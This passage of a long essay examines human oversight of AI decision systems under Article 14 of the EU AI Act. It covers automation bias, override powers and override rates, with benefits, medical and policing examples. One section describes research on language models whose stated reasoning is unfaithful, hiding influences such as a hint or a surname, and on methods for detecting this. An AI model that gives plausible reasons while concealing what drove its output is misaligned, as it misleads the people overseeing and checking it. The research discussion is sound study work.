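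The separate assessments reduced detection from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants took agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the advice was correct, but when the assessments disagreed, participants behaved much as if they had not seen them. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. In a real system, disagreement may well signal an error, so such a display could be more useful, though users would probably need an explanation of what disagreement means.

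A participant who accepted every piece of advice would have been right 75% of the time, but no group averaged more than 67%. Participants overrode correct advice about twice as often as they corrected wrong advice. They were not professionals, though, and spent only about a minute on each car. A case handler knows the benefit rules and can open the wage records, which should help, though less if the handler has four minutes and a long queue.

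The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. When a system gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple, easily readable explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often, despite their professional knowledge.

People also respond differently to the same explanation format. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which participants first chose correctly and then saw a wrong suggestion from an AI. Participants without AI experience switched to the wrong answer most often when they saw text explanations, in 73.3% of those cases. Among participants with experience, the figure was 36.9% for text and 59.0% for bar charts. Participants reported their own experience, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Still, a provider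 that tests its explanations only on its own engineers may learn little about how case handlers will react.

Earlier research is mixed but tends toward the same conclusion. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations did not improve it further. They also cite more encouraging results. In one study, showing people the most important features led them to accept more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice. In another, inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less specifically on wrong outputs.

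Other work they review suggests that people's reliance depends more on being able to verify a claim themselves than on getting an explanation. This seems the most useful finding for a benefits office. A link from "deposit in March" to the wage record would probably help a handler more than a well-written paragraph of reasons. The finding also fits Gaube and colleagues' view that error detection depends partly on how detectable the errors are. They say only that explanations and information about uncertainty "may be" prerequisites for effective oversight, and the experiments justify that caution.

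### When a language model explains itself

A benefits system built on a language model can write reasons for its recommendations, and they will usually read well. For example, it might recommend repayment and write that the March payment exceeds the declared income and that no payslip accounts for it. These reasons may not be what led the model to its recommendation.

A model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful in two ways. It may give reasons that played no part in the answer, or leave out something that did. One of the prompts in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models against both. To test for omissions, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model adopts the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study found that reasoning models, which are trained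 to write out long chains of steps before answering, disclosed their reliance on such hints less than 20% of the time. Other studies reviewed in the same paper found reasoning models more faithful than models without this training, though far from perfect.

Researchers also alter the model's reasoning directly. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert an error into its steps, it probably did not depend on those steps. The results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a provider cannot apply a figure from a published test to housing benefit claims.

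In a benefits office, the unmentioned hint could be a foreign surname. Suppose the surname makes the model more likely to recommend repayment, but the stated reasons mention only the deposit and the payslip. A handler could check every stated reason against the file and find each one true. To discover the surname's effect, someone would have to run the same claims again with different surnames, or compare results across many claimants.

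Newer methods examine the model's internal computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates this computation into words at each step of the model's reasoning, then trains a classifier on the result to detect unfaithful reasoning. The paper reports that the method carries over to different datasets and model designs. A provider might use a similar method in testing, but a case handler could not use it during a review.

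Stated reasons can be useful even when they are unfaithful, because they contain claims that a handler can check. If the model writes that no payslip accounts for the payment, the handler can look for one. But the handler should treat the text as an argument for repayment, which may be good or bad, and not as a record of how the model reached its recommendation.

### Whether measured reliability is enough

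An overseer might not need explanations. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown how often they help and whom they harm. On this view, a handler properly understands a benefits system if they know its error rates for each group, can trust its scores and get a warning when a claim is unfamiliar. Article 13 lends this view some support because it requires information about explanations only "where applicable". The experiments do too, since explanations did little to help people spot errors and sometimes made wrong advice more persuasive.

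Repayment demands go to individuals, and even a well-calibrated score will be wrong for some of them. If the agency acts on 1,000 recommendations with a score of 0.87, about 130 people will get a demand for money they do not owe. All 1,000 have the same score, so the handler cannot use it to find the 130. Some violations of rights may not affect accuracy. If a claimant's surname raises her score and she really was overpaid, the recommendation counts as correct, although the agency may have singled her out unlawfully. Giving her an error rate would also not meet the agency's duty under Article 86 to explain the main elements of its decision.

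These objections show that handlers need reasons they can check in the individual case, not that they need to understand the inside of the model. In the €2,300 case, a handler needs to know that the recommendation rests on the March deposit, and then needs to see the payslip or talk to the claimant. Fink takes a similar view in Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, arguing that people are poor at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but can give those affected a hearing, which she calls the "ear". A phone call about the deposit might correct the mistake in a few minutes, but it would not uncover the effect of a surname, because neither the handler nor the claimant would have reason to suspect one.

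## Guarding against automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically, or too much. A case handler who reads the system's recommendation to "reclaim €2,300" before opening the claimant's file starts the review with an answer already in mind. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors that result from this bias. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the handler demands repayment although a payslip in the file explains the money. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. If the system recommends no change for someone the agency underpays, the handler may close the file without noticing the underpayment.

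Commission errors are easier to guard against than omission errors because the screen shows a claim that the handler can check. To catch an omission error, the handler would have to search the file without any particular reason to.

People can also make the opposite error and ignore sound advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this disuse and notes that false alarms often cause it. A handler who has opened ten pointless warnings this week may well skip the eleventh. Automation bias lowers the detection rate, but a safeguard that makes people suspicious of everything only replaces that problem with unwarranted distrust, which raises the false override rate.

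### Why people rely too much

Psychologists explain automation bias mainly through attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced over-reliance to how people allocate limited attention. People check a reliable system less closely and usually lose nothing by it, but they also rarely see what its mistakes look like.

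According to the EDPS, operators also defer to a system's apparent expertise when they feel unqualified to challenge it, and they may avoid overriding it in case it turns out to have been right. A handler is easier to blame for wrongly cancelling a repayment demand, which is a personal mistake that a manager can see, than for wrongly confirming one as the system recommended.

Working conditions also affect automation bias. FernUniversität in Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem* warns that the risk is greatest where people regularly make many similar decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical professionals read tissue samples, AI advice influenced their final judgements more when they were under time pressure. People also defer more when an output is hard to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A handler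 who has four minutes per claim and must look up wage records in a separate program is short of time and cannot easily check the output.

Language models may worsen automation bias because they present advice in fluent, confident prose. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly.

### What Article 14(4)(b) requires

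In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(4)(b) requires overseers to be able to "remain aware" that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. This applies particularly to systems that make recommendations, as the benefits system does.

The word "remain" suggests that awareness has to last as long as the person oversees the system, so one slide in an induction course is unlikely to be enough. "Automatically relying" covers a handler who approves recommendations without thinking, whether they are right or wrong. The word "output" fits commission errors better than omission errors, although a provider could hardly argue that "no action needed" is not an output.

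Article 14(4) describes awareness of automation bias and does not require the bias to be absent, or even small. A handler who knows she trusts the system too much has that awareness even if she continues to do so. Checking every file does not give a handler that awareness if she has never heard of automation bias.

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) know, Article 14 is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, they report finding little explanation for this in the legislative history. The reference to automation bias was already in the Commission's 2021 draft, and an opinion of the European Parliament had cited experiments on over-reliance, but the recitals of the final Act do not discuss this. They suggest that the provision's weak wording may reflect unsettled science.

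They worry most that providers will treat the duty as a notification requirement and add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They argue that this is not enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider therefore has to find out whether its measures made people aware of the bias, and the measures should also make the bias less likely.

Providers should have to reduce automation bias, but Article 14(1) supports that duty better than Article 14(4)(b) does. A provider could reply that Article 14(4)(b) requires only awareness of the bias, and that lawmakers could have written "reduce" if they had meant it. It would be harder to argue that people can "effectively" oversee a system, as Article 14(1) requires, if tests show that they approve nearly all of its mistakes.

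Laux and Ruschemeier also object that Article 14(4)(b) places the duty on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer controls many of the other causes of automation bias, including workload, training, accountability and the social environment at work. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot give the agency's handlers ten minutes per claim. To close this gap, they would read the deployer's duty under Article 26(2) to provide competence, training and support as including awareness of automation bias. They present this reading as plausible, but Article 26 does not mention the bias.

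They also see a risk of overcorrection. A provider worried about Article 14(4)(b) could design its system to encourage doubt about every output. The extra mistakes would harm the deployer and people whose claims a handler wrongly rejected against the system's advice. Lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep humans in charge of decisions, but the Act does not say so.

Laux and Ruschemeier note that the exemptions from high-risk status take no account of automation bias. They propose that providers who claim an exemption should first have to address Article 14(4)(b).

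### How wrong advice affects experts

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting findings. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

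| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, so FernUniversität in Hagen goes too far in stating that expertise does not protect against automation bias. But even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong, so an agency could not rely on experience alone.

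The figures do not show how often a real system would mislead radiologists. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, and 30% of its suggestions in the main set were wrong. The radiologists also had suggestions for every mammogram, so the drop from 82.3% to 45.5% combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Researchers need to know how people perform unaided to separate the two.

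A smaller study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 made that comparison with a commercial system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The final test set had 60 cases. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These were omission errors by readers whose median experience was 14 years, according to *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract on the work by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

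Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. In the cases with missed cancers, they made fewer fixations per second with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47), and the fixations were slightly shorter. This fits the attention explanation, but such small differences can hardly account for the whole drop in sensitivity.

The readers handled false alarms much better. They cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21% unaided. In one such case, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did so with it. The AI's low scores for its marks, 10% and 35%, may have reassured them. Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain some of the missed cancers.

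AI can still improve performance overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and on average distinguished those with cancer from those without it better when they used AI.

A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose case handlers working alone decide 80% of claims correctly. With a right recommendation they decide 90% correctly, and with a wrong one only 50%. If the system is right in a share *a* of cases, then:

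share of correct decisions = 0.90*a* + 0.50(1 − *a*)

On ordinary claims, where the system is right 90% of the time, handlers using it are right 86% of the time, which is better than when they work alone. On claims involving back pay, where the system is right only half the time, their accuracy falls to 70%. The system helps only where it is right in more than 75% of cases. An agency that looked only at average accuracy could therefore miss the harm to people whose claims involve back pay.

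### Advice from language models

Trials with language models have found both over-reliance and neglect of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model either rejected good advice or never asked the questions that would have produced it.

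Later trials found more benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 managed patient cases better but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians made better diagnoses with a model than with conventional resources, whether the model gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

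These averages do not show what happens when the advice is wrong. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, who gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations did not prevent this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect support pushed accuracy below its unaided level. The article on psychologists reports that a randomised trial of physicians using a language model also found significant automation bias.

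A real-world trial offers some evidence against automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians copied the assessments of a chatbot that prepared patients' consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. Wholesale copying therefore seems unlikely. But the comparison did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong, and copying an assessment that the physician would have reached anyway would be hard to detect.

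Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer takes this as evidence that Article 14(4)(b) cannot prevent automation bias. But the clinicians were not subject to Article 14, and 45.5% is a share of the errors, not of the diagnoses. If AI had greatly reduced the total number of errors, that share could be high even though patients were better off.

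### Hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants performed.

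The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done two tasks. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a proxy for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" model took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" model ignored both attributes. About a third of the professionals saw the generic model's recommendations, a third saw the fair model's, and a third had no AI.

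| | No AI | Generic model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment from the applicants chosen (points) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Loan repayment if the lender had followed the model | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved if the employer had followed the model | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, little more than chance. They did no better with AI than without it, and they followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women, but the generic model's advice shifted their choices towards men and against Italians.

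In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a computer's advice) rather than automation bias. That is a fair description of the average, but the professionals still discriminated more in the direction the generic model suggested, even though they ignored most of the advice. A low rate of agreement with a system therefore does not prove that its overseers are correcting its biases.

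The aversion may also have done less harm than the table suggests. The researchers trained the models on the same applicants whom the professionals later judged and kept no separate test set, so the figures may overstate how good the advice was. The professionals also got no feedback to help them judge whether to trust it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they needed clearer guidance on when to override the advice. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and paying closer attention to the screen would not change that.

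### What the countermeasures achieve

Training is the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is thin. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models may help physicians more when the physicians are also trained in AI literacy. A greater average benefit wouldn't show that training helps them reject wrong advice. The 2023 mammography experiment suggests how training could backfire, since its first ten cases taught the radiologists to trust a system that later misled them. An agency that demonstrates its benefits system only on claims the system gets right may teach its handlers the same trust. It would be better to include claims involving back pay that the system got wrong.

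Asking people to decide before they see the output should stop the recommendation from shaping their first impression. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. However, in a mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists followed a wrong AI recommendation in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and still changed to the wrong answer in 33.9% when they judged first. Judging first protects a decision only if the person is prepared to defend it after seeing the output.

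Forming an independent view also takes time. If it added five minutes to each ten-minute review, the benefits office would need 15 handlers instead of ten. The office could limit the extra work by requiring independent judgement only for large repayment demands, but small demands can also push a poor household into debt.

Pesapane and colleagues had more success with heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. Radiologists using them followed wrong advice in 17.8% of cases when they saw the AI's advice first and 17.2% when they made their own judgment first, AuntMinnieEurope reports. When the researchers had not tampered with the advice, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. However, only six radiologists took part, and visual explanations did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

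Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* may help explain the difference. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A heatmap can direct a radiologist to a spot that takes seconds to inspect. A link to the wage record could help a case handler in the same way.

Like the EDPS, the 2023 mammography study's lead author recommends showing how confident the system is. The recommendation appears in an article by the RSNA, a radiologists' society, but the study did not test it. Calibrated scores can help with commission errors but do little against omission errors, because a cancer that the system has not marked has no score. The commercial tool in the 2026 study displayed scores, and its users still overlooked the cancers it had missed.

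A provider can reduce omissions by making the system flag more cases. The 2026 study recommends that vendors prioritize avoiding missed cancers, because readers seem better at dismissing false alarms. But it warns against adding more prompts. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. Frequent false alarms may also teach people to ignore the system.

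Prompts to reconsider are cheaper. Laux and Ruschemeier describe proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in courts, especially in the United States, such as on-screen reminders that judgement is fallible, a slower pace, and records that show patterns in a person's decisions. It is unclear how well these would work against automation bias, which is mainly a problem of attention, because people soon stop noticing a reminder that appears with every claim.

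Lighter caseloads would give handlers more time for each review. If time pressure strengthens reliance on AI advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* found, this should weaken that reliance. It probably would not eliminate it, since AI advice also influenced people without time pressure in the pathology experiment. Lighter caseloads are also the most expensive measure, because the benefits office would need ten handlers instead of four to allow ten minutes per review.

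The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability. People who expect to justify their decisions may check more carefully. But if managers ask for a justification only when a handler overrides the system, accepting its advice becomes the safe choice. An agency would do better to ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that followed the recommendation.

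### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Article 14(4)(b) relies on the idea that people who know about automation bias will resist it. The Joint Research Centre's experiment comes close to testing this. The researchers told professionals who used the generic model that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed separate grades for each characteristic, so a woman might have two minus signs beside "Female". These professionals followed the advice as readily as those given a model described as fair.

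This warning was about a bias in the system, not the overseer's own tendency to over-rely on it, so it does not settle whether warning overseers about that tendency works. Such a warning seems less likely to work, though, because it does not identify which recommendation is wrong or what to check. If over-reliance comes from a drop in attention that people do not notice, knowing about it in general will not help them recognize when it is happening.

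Awareness of automation bias may still be a useful first step. It may make a handler more willing to accept a slower procedure, and it may lead a manager to stop treating a high approval rate as a sign of good work. The EU Policy Lab, which ran the Joint Research Centre's study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. For a provider, a warning in the manual is weak evidence of compliance unless tests show that it changes what people do.

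Awareness might work better if it were specific. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. For example, the agency could tell a handler that she had approved eight of the ten wrong recommendations found in last month's audit, six of them involving back pay, so that she would know what to look for. These experiments did not test such feedback, but it fits the word "remain" better than a one-off warning does.

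### Proving bias in a single case

Researchers can detect automation bias because they know the right answers and can compare many decisions. A claimant challenging a €2,300 repayment order has only one decision to examine. The handler who made it may have trusted the system too much, but may also have misunderstood the rules on back pay or been unable to find the payslip. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the bias can rarely be proved from a single decision, and that re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would usually cost too much.

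People may also disagree about what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind them to the provider's threshold. If nobody can establish the correct outcome, it is hard to show that automation bias led the overseer away from it.

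They think expert testimony about working conditions is the most practical form of evidence. An expert could examine what the handlers knew about automation bias and use time stamps to see how long they spent on each claim. Forty approvals in a row at 20 seconds each would suggest that nobody was reading the files. That would be evidence against the whole oversight arrangement, and a regulator could use it more easily than a claimant, since the agency holds the logs.

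Data protection law may give the claimant another route. In SCHUFA, a case about a credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the final decision rests decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can count as automated even when the provider and deployer have met their duties on automation bias. The claimant would still have to show that the recommendation was decisive, but she would not have to prove what the handler was thinking.

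Laux and Ruschemeier propose making the duty more concrete by having the harmonised standards for Article 14 refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep their safeguards up to date with the evidence. Testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias would be most reliable, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find this too expensive. They suggest a cheaper checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, which would at least require someone to ask how many minutes a handler has for each claim.

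## Overriding an output and stopping the system

A case handler who discovers that the €2,300 was back pay still has to deal with the system's recommendation. Article 14(4)(d), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the handler be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Point (e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

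AESIA's guide treats two points, overriding an output and stopping the system, as decisive for how much human oversight a system really has. It recommends the same general measure for both, which is to decide whether people should be in the loop or on the loop. Providers need more detail, because the two points cover at least five different powers.

### Five powers and what each one needs

A handler who does not use the system decides the claim without asking for a recommendation, perhaps because the claimant has a foreign pension that the system handles badly. A handler who disregards an output has seen the recommendation but gives it no weight and works from the file, though the decision may still match it. A handler who overrides an output replaces it, for example changing "reclaim €2,300" to "no repayment". Reversing an output means undoing it later, after the letter has gone out and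 the agency has begun deducting money. Halting the system affects every claim at once.

| Power | Interface | Overseer's authority | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using the system | A way to complete a claim without generating a recommendation | To choose the manual route | Staff who can still assess a claim by hand |
| Disregarding an output | A blank decision form, not one filled in from the recommendation | To decide on the file alone | Time, and access to the claimant's records |
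| Overriding an output | A decision field that is as easy to change as to accept | To decide without an extra signature | No punishment for a reasonable override that proves wrong |
| Reversing an output | A record of every letter, deduction and data transfer that followed from it | To withdraw a decision, or quick access to someone who can | Money for refunds, and contact with other bodies that received the wrong data |
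| Halting the system | A control that works even when the system malfunctions | To stop first and explain afterwards | A fallback that staff have practised |

Article 14 binds the provider, who controls only the interface. The deployer must supply the rest under Article 26, and a gap in any part can make the power to override or stop the system useless. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on the GDPR, gives the example of a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees immediately that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change anything in the system.

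Experts can lack the authority to change how a system is used. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Article 14(4)(d) refers to reversing "the output", which is better read in light of the aim of preventing or minimising harm. The phrase could mean only changing the entry in the system, but then the claimant's file would be corrected while the monthly deduction continued. The provider should therefore at least let staff trace what the output led to. However, the provider cannot make the agency pay a refund, and national administrative law may limit who can withdraw a decision and when.

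Point (e) also covers measures short of a full stop, because it mentions intervening as well as interrupting. For example, a supervisor could exclude claims involving back pay while the system continues to process the others. The article does not require every handler to have the stop control. An agency could sensibly let handlers override outputs and let only a supervisor halt the system, provided that a handler who notices a repeated mistake can reach the supervisor quickly.

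### How often officials depart from the recommendation

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a profiling tool to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, with different access to training, subsidies and other help. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the software proposed a profile by scoring the answers to 24 questions, eight answered from existing records and 16 in an interview. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

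Counsellors could change the proposed profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a ministry figure from 2015. Since 49.3% of counsellors had done it at least once, about half knew how to override the tool but very rarely did. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) cites later research that puts corrections "below 4 per cent".

In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the types of personal data used for profiling should have been set out in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. The government withdrew the tool in 2019. The tool followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it might not count as an AI system under the Act, but the counsellors' position was very close to that of an Article 14 overseer who receives recommendations.

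Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that someone who has attacked a partner will do so again. The risk level determines the protection police offer, from occasional checks to a guard at the victim's home. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure, as do officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The later sources may be repeating the 2014 study rather than confirming its figure independently.

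*El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026), a study of VioGén and RisCanvi, reports that officers can raise the risk level but not lower it. The remaining 5% therefore includes only cases in which officers thought the score was too low, not those in which they thought it was too high.

An override that can only raise a risk score does not fit well with Article 14(4)(d), which does not limit the direction of an override. A provider could defend it as "appropriate and proportionate", because underestimating the danger can lead to a death, while overestimating it mostly takes up police time. But judges can also use the scores when they consider restraining orders, so the accused person has an interest in correcting a score that is too high.

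The Star reports that a judicial review covered 98 women killed by current or former partners after a VioGén assessment, and that the system had scored 55 of them as negligible or low risk. More overrides might have saved some of them. But the psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that about one woman in ten thousand is killed after reporting an assault, so officers would have had to identify very few cases among many similar ones.

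VioGén 2 has since replaced the system behind these figures. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) says the new version uses new risk indicators and recalibrated algorithms, and that the accompanying Protocol 2025 removes the lowest level, "unappreciated" risk. In Navarre, that level covered 791 of 1,956 active cases in February 2025. Officers may depart from the new scores more or less often than they did from the old ones.

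Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks such as reoffending, and staff use the result when they consider prison leave and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, written while the AI Act was still a draft, reports that about 100 "validators" decide whether the risk level fits the information that other staff have entered. A senior official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's result "in 95% of cases, if not more", which is the official's estimate and not a published count.

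RisCanvi was still in use in July 2026, according to Martínez Cristóbal. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that the Catalan government had planned to update it in 2025. Ara also reported that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time. Override rates don't capture these cases because there was no current score to accept or reject.

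### What a low override rate can and cannot prove

It is tempting to conclude that officials who agree with a system 95% of the time are deferring to it. They may be, but they would also agree 95% of the time if the system were right in 95% of cases and they caught every mistake. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, then:

override rate = *e* × detection rate + (1 − *e*) × false override rate

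Suppose two agencies each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 50. In the first, 50 recommendations are wrong and the handlers correct them all. In the second, 200 are wrong, and the handlers correct 20 of them and change 30 that were right. Both agencies have an override rate of 5%, but the first makes no wrong decisions and the second makes 210.

A low override rate becomes informative once someone has measured the error rate independently. Handlers cannot correct more outputs than they change, so their detection rate can be no higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If an audit finds that 20% of recommendations are wrong and handlers override only 5%, they are catching at most a quarter of the errors.

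It is hard to define what makes a risk score wrong. An official report from 2014, cited by AlgorithmWatch, found that RisCanvi had rated 77% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. More than four in five of the prisoners it flagged as medium or high risk did not reoffend. These figures are consistent with a reoffending rate of about 11%. Out of 1,000 prisoners, the tool would then flag 85 of the 110 who reoffend and 383 of the 890 who do not, so only 18% of those flagged would reoffend. A validator who confirms a high rating for someone who does not reoffend has not necessarily made a mistake, since "high risk" may mean a one in five chance of reoffending.

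A 2024 audit by the data firm Dribia found the opposite weakness. Martínez Cristóbal reports that the full version of RisCanvi missed 72% of prisoners who later reoffended violently, because the administration had set it to avoid false alarms. The two reports cover different periods and versions of the tool, and neither shows how many of the missed prisoners an expert would have identified without the tool.

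The researcher Castillo Ocaranza found a Catalan tool of this kind to be about as accurate as human experts, which makes officials' frequent agreement with it less suspicious. But the tool tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be stricter on their own, very frequent agreement suggests that the score changes some of their decisions.

In Poland, nobody could have calculated an error rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. An auditor could only have reassessed a sample of people against the legal test of whether the help suited their needs.

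Staff can also influence a result without overriding it. The Polish questionnaire offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not among them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. An answer chosen to steer the result appears in the records as agreement with the system, as does a decision by a housing benefit handler who disregards the recommendation but reaches the same conclusion from the file.

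The Dutch Data Protection Authority regards the override rate as only a starting point for investigation. It suggests planting misleading data or outputs to see whether staff notice, asking staff to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, and tracking complaints. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi to study how such a tool affects people's predictions. The 95% estimate does not include that kind of comparison.

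An agency could also use its own records to check how many overrides a second reviewer upholds and whether staff edit their answers just before a score appears. It could compare handlers with similar caseloads too. If one overrides 10% of recommendations and another overrides none, at least one of them is probably misjudging when to override.

### Why accepting is easier than overriding

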